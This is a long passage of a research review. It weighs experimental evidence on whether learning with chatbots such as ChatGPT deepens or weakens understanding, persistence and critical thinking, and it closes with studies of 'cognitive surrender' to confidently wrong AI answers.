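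Half of the pupils in Group 2 preferred having both the chatbot and notes, and only 16 percent preferred the chatbot alone. Some said that notes helped them remember or that they liked having their own work. Half of the reasons pupils gave for preferring the chatbot alone were that it did the work for them.

Medical students showed a similar gap. *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education* reports that students found a chatbot easier and more satisfying than their usual materials, but measures of depth and critical thinking did not improve significantly. One student said it was good for specific queries but could not "show how everything is related".

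### Asking a chatbot or following links

When most adults want to find something out, they search the web rather than take notes. Increasingly, they ask a chatbot or read the AI summary at the top of the search results. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), the marketing researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 participants that compare these ways of learning about a topic.

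In most of the experiments, participants researched an everyday topic with one tool or the other, for as long as they liked, and then wrote advice on it to a friend. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. In the first, 1,104 people recruited online learned how to plant a vegetable garden using either Google or ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They then put less thought into their advice, felt less ownership of it, and wrote shorter advice that was more like everyone else's.

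This could have happened simply because Google led people to a wider range of facts. To test that, Melumad and Yun ran a second experiment with 1,979 people, each of whom could type only one query. Whatever they typed, they saw the same facts, either spread across a list of linked websites or combined in a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment, on how to lead a healthier life, kept everyone on Google and compared ordinary links with Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above them. In both experiments, people who read summaries still produced thinner advice.

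In the fourth experiment in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025), other people rated the advice that participants had written in the third. The raters didn't know which tool the writers had used. They found the advice from people who had learned from AI less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to say they would follow it.

Yun's proposed explanation is similar to that of Kreijkes and colleagues. Yun told New Mexico State University's newsroom that search forces people to "pose queries, compare sources and synthesize", while a language model replaces all that effort with one summary.

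Advice to a friend has one clear advantage over a questionnaire as a measure of how deeply someone has learned, because other people can read and judge it. But it reflects motivation as well as knowledge. Someone may know a lot about tomatoes and still write two lines, particularly when, as Hedrih notes, the payment for taking part doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. A knowledge test a few days later would have separated what people knew from how much effort they put into writing it down.

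Chatbot users also wrote more similar advice, but this finding is even harder to interpret. If they all read much the same summary, while people in the other group each chose which pages to open, the chatbot users' advice would be more alike even if both groups thought equally hard. The readers' ratings are better evidence that something was missing.

People don't always mistake ease for learning. Melumad and Yun's participants who used AI felt that they had learned less, which agrees with the other measures. In the English schools, however, pupils rated the chatbot as more helpful than the method that worked better. The difference may come from the questions, since "helpful" and "learned new things" are not the same. It may also matter that Melumad and Yun's participants each used only one tool and had nothing to compare it with.

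### Links and notepads that people leave unused

A chatbot that showed its sources still left people with shallower knowledge than ordinary search did when Melumad and Yun tested it on roughly 800 people. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only about one in four clicked on even one link. Melumad writes that once participants had a summary, they weren't motivated to dig into the original sources.

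People behave similarly outside the laboratory. In early 2026, researchers writing in ProMarket had over 1,000 people install a browser extension that removed Google's AI Overviews for a random subset of them. Over two weeks, when an Overview appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary links to other sites by 39.8 percent. The experiment didn't measure what anyone learned, but a reader who never opens an article can't notice that it rests on, say, a survey of 40 people unless the summary mentions it.

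Kreijkes and colleagues found the same thing in pupils' notes. Pupils could use the chatbot to clear up difficulties and then write notes in their own words, but a quarter of them mostly copied. In both studies, people could still have done the more demanding work, and many didn't. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, who was not involved in Melumad and Yun's work, told Science News Explores that how effective the tool is depends on how people use it. This is true, but not very reassuring if people mostly use it in the less effective way.

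### Debated topics

*Search or Chat?* (2026) comes closer to testing how people judge an argument, which neither gardening advice nor a history quiz requires. In its experiment, people recruited online learned about long-debated topics with either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers found no difference between the groups in "argument expansion" or "critical reflection".

One explanation is that people already have opinions on such topics. Someone who has argued about the death penalty for 20 years may not change how she thinks about it after one session with any tool. In exploratory analyses, the results differed with how strongly people held their views and with their intellectual humility, roughly how ready they are to admit they might be wrong. Finding no difference also doesn't prove there is none. The researchers measured learning only immediately afterwards, and an effect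 like the one in the English schools might not appear until days later.

By contrast, an earlier experiment, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), found that students who used language models for a scientific inquiry made less mental effort but also went into less depth than students who used search engines. So it is reasonably clear that people who read an AI summary of a practical topic have less to say about it afterwards than people who read the web pages. It is still uncertain whether they also become worse at weighing the two sides of an argument, and *Search or Chat?* gives some reason to doubt it.

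If the problem is that people skip the effortful step when a chatbot can do it for them, a designer could make that step harder to skip. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest two ways. Pupils could read the text and question the chatbot first, then close it and take notes, or they could use the chatbot while taking notes in a notepad that blocks pasting. Neither has been through a trial yet, though the second would need only a small change to their software. Pupils could still retype the chatbot's answers, but they would have to read them to do so.

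## Learning a new topic and writing an essay with a chatbot

In the English schools and in Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who used a chatbot did worse than people who took notes or searched the web. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that a chatbot helped. At Middlebury College in Vermont, USA, they had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with AI and some without. The students with AI scored higher on tests taken without it, both straight afterwards and a week later. They used standard ChatGPT and had no training in how to learn with it, which makes this the strongest result so far in favour of ordinary chatbots.

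### Two sessions, a week apart

The experiment took place in spring 2025 with 211 students. The recruitment notices described "a study on learning" and did not mention AI. For each time slot, the researchers opened two computer labs, allowed AI in one and banned it in the other, and assigned students to the labs at random.

Each student received one of three topics: blockchain (the shared record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin), carbon capture, or the gene-editing method CRISPR. Few knew much about their topic, and they averaged 30 percent on a short multiple-choice test. They then had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone received an introductory text that takes about five minutes to read. The AI group also had ChatGPT open on their computers, running the GPT-4o model, and the control group had Google. Both groups could use Wikipedia, the college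 library and other websites. Students were told to work as they would on a college assignment, and two supervisors watched each lab. Afterwards, everyone answered five new multiple-choice questions without help.

About a week later, 204 of the students came back. They answered ten more questions and spent 20 minutes writing a second essay on the same topic but from a different prompt, with no AI, notes or internet. Nobody had told them to expect another test, and only about 5 percent had looked anything up in the meantime, so the second session measured retention as well as unassisted performance.

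### Test scores

On the first test, the control group answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. On a longer test a week later, the control group averaged 49.5 percent and the AI group scored 5.1 points higher. This difference is also 0.27 standard deviations because scores on the second test were less spread out.

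The differences in knowledge were modest. The AI group got about a third of a question more right on the five-question test and half a question more on the ten-question test. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 0.4 to 13 percentage points on the first test and 0.6 to 9.6 on the second, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. But it would be odd for the same group to score higher by chance on both tests, which used different questions, and the second result is more important for learning.

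About a third of the students who were allowed to use AI didn't use the ChatGPT account, and the averages include them. If permission alone made no difference to those students, the whole gain came from the other two-thirds, and the effect on them was about 10 points on the first test.

The students with AI did not feel that they had learned more. Both groups rated their knowledge at about 4.8 out of 10 after studying. At the end of the second session, the researchers asked the students how much AI had changed their score, or would have changed it. The AI group guessed 3.8 points on average, close to the actual 5.1, while the control group greatly overestimated the change, guessing 25. The AI group's guesses are more encouraging than the pupils' ratings in the English schools.

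### Essays

The essays come closer to measuring critical thinking than the multiple-choice tests do. One prompt asked students to decide which of three barriers to carbon capture was most critical to overcome first, and to support their answer with examples. Graders with a master's degree or doctorate scored each essay without knowing which group the student was in, and a language model scored it too.

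In the first session, when the AI group could use ChatGPT to write, their essays scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. (An earlier draft, which Contractor and Reyes released in March 2026, had reported better first essays.) A week later, when everyone wrote alone, the students who had learned with AI scored 0.41 points higher out of 10 for style and clarity (0.30 standard deviations) and the same amount higher for relevance to the prompt (0.26 standard deviations).

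The other three scores, for accuracy, organisation and use of evidence, were also higher, but not clearly so, and the graders' overall rating was not clearly higher either. Taken alone, the human graders' scores show a statistically significant gain only in style, and the language model's scores show one only in accuracy. Use of evidence, the score that matters most for judging claims, was 0.31 points higher, and there would be about an 11 percent chance of a difference at least that large if AI had no effect. The essays are decent evidence that AI did not make students worse at writing an argument alone a week later, but weak evidence that it made them better at reasoning.

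### How the students spent their time, and who gained

Both groups studied for about 33 minutes. By the students' own estimates, the control group spent 53 percent of that time on drafting, editing and other writing. The AI group's share was 5.3 percentage points lower, and its share for reading and searching was 4.4 points higher. Contractor and Reyes think this shift helps to explain the learning gains, but it amounts to less than two minutes, so it seems unlikely to explain all of them. The AI group also enjoyed the task more, by about two-thirds of a point on a ten-point scale, and many of them got explanations on demand.

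Stronger students gained more. On the first test, AI raised scores by only 0.05 standard deviations in the quarter with the lowest college grades, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 in the other three quarters. The pattern was similar for admissions test scores, with almost no gain in the lowest quarter and the largest gain, 0.40, in the third. Each quarter contained only about 50 students, so the exact figures are unreliable. But even the lowest quarter averaged 1185 on the SAT, the main US admissions test, which is higher than about three-quarters of test takers score. If weaker students do benefit less, an ordinary reader might gain less than the average Middlebury student.

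The AI group also broke the rules more often. In the control group, 4.9 percent of students broke test rules in front of a supervisor or later admitted using AI without permission. The rate was 12.6 percentage points higher in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about 2.2 points of the 6.7-point gain on the first test. They reach this figure by multiplying the 12.6-point difference in rule-breaking by the 17.4 points by which rule-breakers outscored other students. But cheating's share could be larger if the rule-breakers were weaker students who would have scored below average without it. The gain a week later is harder to explain by cheating, because the extra violations happened on the first test.

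### Asking for explanations or asking for finished text

ChatGPT can explain a topic to a student or write the essay for her. Contractor and Reyes call the first use augmentation and the second automation, and they used a language model to sort the students' conversations into the two types. Among the students who used AI, 49 percent only asked for explanations or similar help, 32 percent only had it write text for them, 8 percent did both, and the rest chatted about something else.

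One student asked ChatGPT to explain blockchain, then asked, "What does proposing a new block mean?" Another pasted in the essay question and asked for at least 500 words. After ChatGPT wrote them, the student pasted back a lightly edited version and asked how many words it had.

Contractor and Reyes compared each type of user with the control group. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. The essay figures are for overall quality.

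| Difference from the control group (SD) | Asked for explanations | Had text written |
|---|---|---|
| First test | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| First essay, with AI | +0.05 | +0.54 |
| Test a week later | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| Essay a week later, without AI | +0.22 | +0.02 |

Students who had ChatGPT write text for them produced much better essays in the first session but lost the whole advantage when they wrote alone, as one would expect if the quality had come from ChatGPT. Those who asked for explanations wrote ordinary essays at first and somewhat better ones later. Grading only the first essays would therefore have identified the wrong group as the better learners.

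However, this comparison was not randomised. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned access to AI, but the students chose how to use it. Students who are curious about gene editing may be more likely to ask questions about it, while bored students ask for an essay. The curious students would then remember more a week later whatever tool they had used. Because the control group contains both kinds of student, comparing it with only the curious AI users would make asking for explanations look more useful than it is. The researchers adjusted for differences such as grades and earlier knowledge, but they did not measure students' interest in the topic.

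The groups were also small. Only 43 students asked the chatbot for explanations and 29 had it write text, and both figures include students who did both. On the test a week later, the confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.59 for the first group and from −0.19 to 0.57 for the second. These overlap almost completely, so the data don't show that one group remembered more than the other. The groups differed more clearly in their essays, but the later gain among students who asked for explanations could be due to chance.

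Another problem is that a student can ask for an explanation and still hand over the thinking. After ChatGPT had explained blockchain, the first student gave it the essay question, which asked for the two applications with the greatest potential. ChatGPT suggested supply chains and digital identity, and the student wrote the essay. The researchers present this conversation as an example of augmentation, but choosing the two applications was the main judgement the question called for, and ChatGPT had already suggested an answer. For critical thinking, it matters whether the AI supplies the conclusion as well as whether it writes the text.

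In *From Offloading to Engagement* (2025), Gerlich ran an experiment with 150 people in Germany, Switzerland and the UK to try to change how they used a chatbot. They wrote about the advantages and disadvantages of democracy without AI, with ChatGPT, and with ChatGPT after some training. The training taught them to think first, use the chatbot for specific research, build the argument themselves and then review it. Raters judged the reasoning to be better in the answers people wrote with ChatGPT after training than in those they wrote with it without training. But people wrote all three answers in one session, and the paper says both that the order varied and that everyone started without AI. If the trained attempt usually came last, people had already answered the same question twice. They also had ChatGPT while they wrote, so the result measures how well they performed with its help.

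### The average across 14 experiments

Contractor and Reyes also did a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one average. They found 13 other randomised experiments that gave some students AI and later tested them without it. Adding four estimates from their own experiment brought the total to 26 estimates, and the average effect was 0.18 standard deviations in favour of AI.

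The results of individual studies vary a lot. Bastani and colleagues found that Turkish high-school students who practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than the control group on a later exam. Programming students in Munich did better on an exercise when they had ChatGPT, but learned no more from the exercise than students without AI. Hou and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised engineering students' scores by 0.86 standard deviations when they followed a set way of questioning it, but by only 0.09 when they used it as they liked.

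The 0.18 figure averages results from standard ChatGPT, tutoring systems and lessons in which a teacher guided the use of AI, so it doesn't estimate the effect of an ordinary chatbot alone. The studies also covered maths, programming, medicine and other school or university subjects, and a reader's ability to judge an unfamiliar article may not improve in the same way.

The average also depends on which studies are included. Contractor and Reyes left out experiments that compared AI with another active way of learning, such as Kreijkes and colleagues' comparison with note-taking. This is reasonable if the question is whether AI is better than no AI, but it removes some of the tougher comparisons. They also required that students take the test without AI, but included the first-session essays from their own study, which the AI group wrote with ChatGPT available. Removing that estimate would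 change little, because it is one of 26 and close to the average.

### The MIT study and "cognitive debt"

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study from the MIT Media Lab (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays in groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine, and one used no tools. Everyone wore scalp electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. In a fourth session, with 18 of the participants, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT. The four sessions were spread over four months.

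The researchers measured how closely the signals from different electrodes were related, which they call connectivity. It was strongest in the group with no tools, weaker with a search engine and weakest with ChatGPT. People who had used ChatGPT also felt less ownership of their essays and had more trouble quoting from them minutes later. When they wrote without it in the fourth session, their connectivity in some frequency bands was still lower. Kosmyna and colleagues call this lasting effect "cognitive debt", since the writer saves effort now but is worse off later.

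The claim of a debt depends on the fourth session, which is the weakest part of the study. Only 18 people took part, split between the two kinds of switch. In a *Comment on* the MIT study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that these people had seen their essay questions before, and that no group answered a familiar question with the same tool as before. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of practice. The MIT paper also contradicts itself about this session, reporting in one place that people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just started using it, and in another place the reverse.

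The EEG results also have problems. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. Even if AI made no difference, about 50 of 1,000 tests would come out as significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. They write that they corrected for this where several comparisons were involved, but they don't explain the correction well enough for anyone to check it. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy, shifts in attention or lower motivation rather than less thinking.

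The finding that ChatGPT users had trouble quoting their own essays is easier to believe, but it shows less than it seems to. It is no surprise that people can't repeat a sentence they pasted in from ChatGPT. Stanković and colleagues add that remembering one sentence is a poor measure of learning, and that understanding the argument would be a better one. The researchers who ran the study did ask participants about their arguments but reported no results from those questions. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used nothing. That fits the simple idea that people remember what they wrote themselves, but not the idea that every outside tool adds to the debt.

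Kosmyna and colleagues write in the abstract of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". They are more cautious on the project website, where they call the study preliminary, note that the participants came from a few neighbouring universities, and warn that the findings may not apply to other tasks. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into a small experiment. The study gives some reason to think that people are less involved in an essay when ChatGPT helps write it, but it doesn't establish that they are less able to think afterwards.

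Contractor and Reyes' second session is a better test of whether writing with ChatGPT harms people's later writing without it. A week after writing one essay with ChatGPT, their AI group did not write worse essays alone. One 35-minute session can't rule out harm that builds up over months, but no study large enough to trust has yet shown such harm.

### Why the results differ

A study of programmers is harder to reconcile with the Middlebury result, because it did test what people had learned. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI impacts skill formation*, had software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. As Contractor and Reyes report, those who learned with an AI assistant scored substantially worse on average on a later test without it. The split at Middlebury would suggest that engineers who asked the assistant how the library worked may have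 learned more than those who had it write the code, but the average alone can't show whether they did.

The task could explain part of the difference. An engineer learns a library largely by writing code with it, so an assistant that writes the code takes away the practice. At Middlebury, students could learn about CRISPR by reading, and the essay was only one part of the work. A student could let ChatGPT draft a paragraph and still learn enough from the text to answer five questions. Students who had ChatGPT write text for them did no worse on the tests than the control group.

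The students also had a reason to learn, because they knew a test would follow the essay and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. The pupils in the English schools did not know about their test, and Melumad and Yun's participants only had to write some advice. People who expect a test are probably more likely to ask a chatbot to explain something and to read the answer carefully.

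The experiments also compared AI with different alternatives. The control group at Middlebury studied however they liked and spent only about 6 percent of their time taking notes, whereas in the English schools the alternative was note-taking. A chatbot could easily be better than ordinary studying and worse than taking notes, in which case both results are right. This difference doesn't explain the conflict with Melumad and Yun, because their participants and the Middlebury control group both had Google. The choice of measure may matter more there. Contractor and Reyes tested what people knew, while Melumad and Yun looked at advice to a friend, which also depends on how much effort people put into it.

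The MIT study and the Middlebury experiment conflict the least, because they measured different things. A student might ask ChatGPT about carbon capture, read the answer and paste part of it into her essay. She could then do well on a test about carbon capture but be unable to quote her essay.

Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that wider use of AI will raise learning overall, because students in the lab had to stay for at least 50 minutes and had nothing to gain by finishing early. Both groups used nearly all of their study time. At home, a student who gets an essay from ChatGPT in five minutes can spend the other 30 on something else. Strömberg and colleagues, whom Contractor and Reyes cite, studied secondary-school students in China and found that AI raised their homework marks but lowered their exam results. The lower results were concentrated among students who finished their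 homework unusually quickly and got unusually high marks for it.

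## What happens when the chatbot is taken away

The Middlebury students who studied with ChatGPT did better on tests taken without it than students who had never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite after only about ten minutes of help. In three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, the researchers randomly chose some to solve short problems with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar, then took it away without warning. On the remaining problems, those people did worse than people who had worked alone from the start, and in two of the experiments they also gave up more often.

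### Reading two short arguments

One experiment tested reading with questions that come closer to critical thinking than the ones in the English schools did. Each problem presents two short texts and asks how the author of one would respond to the other. In one problem, an analyst models a new bus lane and concludes that it would probably leave most commuters worse off, because journeys would take longer in the first year. Two economists with several years of data from other cities argue that travel improves once riders, drivers and agencies adjust. The right answer, out of four options, is that the economists would encourage the analyst to check whether the delays last. Readers have to notice that the analyst's conclusion rests on a single year, but they don't have to think of the objection themselves, since it is among the options, or decide which side has the better evidence.

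Everyone did the first problem alone. For the next five, the AI group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had access to the texts, the question and the options, so participants could get the answer just by asking. The control group had a sidebar of general reading tips instead. Both groups did the last three problems without a sidebar. The researchers recruited 201 people and analysed the results of the 168 who passed an attention check and solved the first problem, 85 with AI and 83 without.

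| Last three reading problems | AI group | Control group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 0.76 | 0.89 | −0.42 |
| Skip rate | 0.08 | 0.01 | +0.42 |

The solve rate is the share of problems people answered correctly. The skip rate, which Liu and colleagues use to measure persistence, is the share they skipped by clicking a button. In this experiment, the skip rate also includes any answer given in under five seconds, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

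On average, the AI group solved about 2.3 of the three problems and the control group about 2.7. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect size runs from −0.73 to −0.11, so the true effect could be large or quite small. Skipping was rare in both groups. The AI group skipped about 20 of its 255 final problems and the control group two or three of 249, so at least about three-quarters of the AI group skipped none.

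A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so the solve rate reflects both skill and willingness to try. Skips account for about 7 points of the 13-point gap in solve rates, and wrong answers account for about 6. On the problems people answered, the AI group got about 83 percent right and the control group about 90 percent. The difference in skill may be larger than that, because people probably skip the problems they would have got wrong.

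### Two experiments with fractions

The other two experiments used fraction problems. In the first, with 354 people, the AI group had access to GPT-5 for 12 problems and then did three without it. Liu and colleagues report on their project page that the AI group solved 57 percent of the last three problems and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 73 percent and skipped 11 percent.

This experiment had a selection flaw, though. Without a pretest, researchers can only screen out people who can't do fractions by their answers to the main problems, where the AI group already has help. People who would fail that screen alone can pass it with GPT-5, so the control group ends up stronger on average. Only the AI group saw a sidebar vanish before the final problems, and that change itself could have been distracting.

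The second fraction experiment, with 667 people, addressed both issues. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, so the researchers could exclude people by skill before anyone had help. The control group also got a sidebar with worked examples, which disappeared when the AI did. This time the AI group solved 71 percent of the final problems and the control group 77 percent, an effect size of −0.19, less than half the earlier one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they skipped problems. The gap in solving remained among people who had solved all three pretest problems, with the AI group at 78 percent and the control group at 85 percent.

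There is fairly good evidence that people solved fewer problems after losing the AI, but weaker evidence that they gave up more, because the largest experiment did not find this effect for the AI group as a whole. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) led with the weaker finding, under a headline about AI eroding people's motivation.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In the second fraction experiment, 61 percent of the AI group reported getting answers directly from the AI, 27 percent reported asking it for hints or clarifications, and 12 percent reported not using it. Those who took answers solved fewer of the final problems than every other group, while those who asked for hints did not do significantly worse than the control group. Between the pretest and the final problems, the skip rate rose by 11 percentage points among people who took answers, 6 points in the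 control group and 4 points among people who asked for hints. The difference in this rise between people who took answers and the control group just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

These figures are only suggestive because, as at Middlebury, people chose how to use the AI, and those who took answers may already have been more likely to skip hard problems. The groups' similar solve and skip rates on the pretest are some evidence against this, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it is a poor measure of who gives up on hard ones. People who had the AI but ignored it also did better than those who took answers. They had more practice, but they may also have been more diligent to begin with. To test whether hints protect people, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to an AI that gives only hints.

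*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the board game Othello. The researchers gave 111 adults an assistant based on GPT-5.5 for one puzzle, then two more puzzles without it. People who asked the assistant for moves more often did better while they had it (a correlation of +0.38) and worse afterwards (−0.22). Those who more often explained their own thinking to the assistant did better afterwards (+0.36). That last result held after the researchers adjusted for signs of skill recorded before the assistant appeared. But some people may simply engage more with the board, which could explain the result, as the researchers acknowledge about a similar finding in an earlier game.

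### Why people might give up sooner

One of two explanations Liu and colleagues propose is that AI changes people's sense of how long work should take. If GPT-5 has just answered five reading questions in a few seconds each, spending two minutes on the sixth feels slow, even though it would have taken two minutes without AI. The more work people hand over, the more tiresome the rest feels, and the more they want to hand over next time. Liu and colleagues doubt that chatbots designed to ask questions would help much, since people would still be tempted to hand over the work.

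The other explanation is that people lose track of what they can do. A reader who works through a hard passage learns that she can, but one who gets the answer from a chatbot doesn't learn this, and may later give up on a passage she could have understood.

The experiments recorded what people solved and skipped, so they don't test either explanation directly. Li and colleagues' results give the second one some support. After playing alone, people who had previously had access to the assistant rated their own success higher than people who had never had it, although they had played hardly any better. They seem to have been left with a less accurate view of their own play. But they overrated themselves, and people who think they are doing well have less reason to give up.

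### Missed practice or lost ability

Liu and colleagues write that AI "impairs" unassisted performance, but their comparison is with people who had spent the session practising, so it doesn't show that AI users became worse than they were before. One of the final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared earlier in both fraction experiments. When it reappeared, the control group had already tried to solve it alone, while many people in the AI group had probably only seen GPT-5 do it.

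People who took answers scored lower on the final problems than on their own pretest, but lower scores would be expected even without a loss of skill, because each pretest problem took one step and two of the three final problems took several. It would also be strange if ten minutes with a chatbot erased arithmetic that adults learned at school. Grace Liu, the study's first author, told Live Science that people may "develop less robust independent capability" if AI routinely removes the struggle. This more modest concern is that people may learn less than they could have, rather than lose skills they already had.

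Motivation could matter too. The researchers told both groups that their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right, so participants could skip problems to save time without losing money. The researchers also urged the control group to take their time in the reading experiment and the second fraction experiment, and recommended pen and paper in the latter. They told the AI group to use the AI however they liked. Some of the control group's advantage may come from that advice, or from having pen and paper at hand for the final problems.

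A person who does worse after losing a chatbot may have missed practice, lost the will to try, or lost some skill. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by adding a group that spends the same time on something unrelated, and by paying a random half of each group for correct final answers. The table shows the results we would expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | AI group compared with the group that did something unrelated | Effect of pay on the AI group's gap with the practice group |
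|---|---|---|
| Missed practice | About the same | Little change |
| Lost motivation | Worse | Gap shrinks |
| Lost skill | Worse | Little change |

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes fact-checking studies in which some participants check claims with AI, some check them without it, and some spend the same amount of time on an unrelated activity. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. Trattner points out that participants who used AI could do worse than those who practised without it and still not have declined from where they started. To show a decline, researchers would also need a pretest as hard as the final test. The delay matters because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

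### Evidence from similar experiments

Some independent evidence suggests that people lose motivation when the chatbot is taken away. Fortune (2025) reported on four experiments, published in *Scientific Reports*, in which 3,500 people did tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second without it. Participants reported an 11 percent drop in intrinsic motivation and a 20 percent rise in boredom. These self-reported feelings don't show whether people did the second task any worse.

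Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no harm from earlier AI use when pay depended on the results. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write an email about it, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Participants could earn up to about $18 in gift cards. People with less education did 0.17 standard deviations better if they had used the assistant, and people with more education did about the same either way. But some may have been repeating the AI's diagnosis. The experiment gives some reason to think that people keep trying after they lose an AI if they have something to gain, but it doesn't show that they could solve a new problem.

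An open re-run of the fraction experiment, described in *Persistence Study Results*, counts skips separately from wrong answers. It also randomly assigns some participants to a short exercise about learning from mistakes and planning what to do when a problem feels hard. If that exercise reduces skipping, motivation probably explains some of the skipping. The project page describes the re-run as "a demonstration, not a serious replication".

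The best evidence for missed practice comes from Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could get help, and paid a bonus for correct solutions throughout. In each puzzle, participants put six objects in order using five clues. Clicking a help button revealed where one object belonged and deducted a fraction of a point.

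All the groups got faster or more accurate, but those with help improved less. People without help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. At the end all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while those who had had none took 92. One would expect this if help replaces practice without damaging any skill. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference in improvement between cheap help and no help was significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided test at the 10 percent level). The help button was also much simpler than a chatbot, which can explain its reasoning.

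In Li and colleagues' Othello experiment, people who lost their AI assistant did no worse than 100 others who had never had one. They finished the later games with an average of 0.25 more discs out of 64, with a confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. The control group had practised on only one puzzle before those games, so the AI group had missed less practice than the people doing fractions. Li and colleagues had also instructed the assistant to act as a coach, required each participant to send at least five messages, and admitted only people who could write a decent prompt. These participants were probably more involved in the game than someone who pastes in a question and copies the answer.

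## Whether people notice when the chatbot is wrong

People who always have a chatbot at hand may not mind being worse at working alone, as long as they can tell when the chatbot is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people can. Across three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts, they secretly made a chatbot give wrong answers about half the time and recorded how often people accepted those answers. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The third experiment tested whether a small bonus and immediate feedback made people more careful.

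### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then:

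x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. Finding the answer takes a little algebra or trial and error, but one addition shows that 10 cents is wrong.

Some participants had a ChatGPT window, running GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. The model had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. It added a short, confident explanation in both cases. It behaved normally on every other subject, and using it was optional.

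In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give correct advice, 25 points more, and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong advice, about 14 points less (the abstract says 15). These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed correct advice 93 percent of the time and wrong advice 80 percent.

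The 80 percent figure makes the harm look larger than it is, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. Someone who thought of 10 cents, asked the chatbot and got the same answer counts as having followed it. The 14-point loss is a better measure because it compares people who used the chatbot with people who had none.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 percent compared with 65 percent for those working alone. Some of this was justified, since they solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall. But their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for those working alone. People who received more wrong answers were not clearly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

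The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 47 to 33 percent, but people with the limit opened the chat about as often as those with unlimited time. Among people with the limit who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71 percent when the chatbot was right and 12 percent when it was wrong.

### Cognitive surrender

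Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning. Nave's example of offloading, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), is again the calculator. They define offloading more narrowly than usual, since surrender would be an extreme kind of offloading under the usual definition. Surrender also differs from overreliance, because a person who accepts an answer without thinking has surrendered even if the answer is correct and she had no reason to check it.

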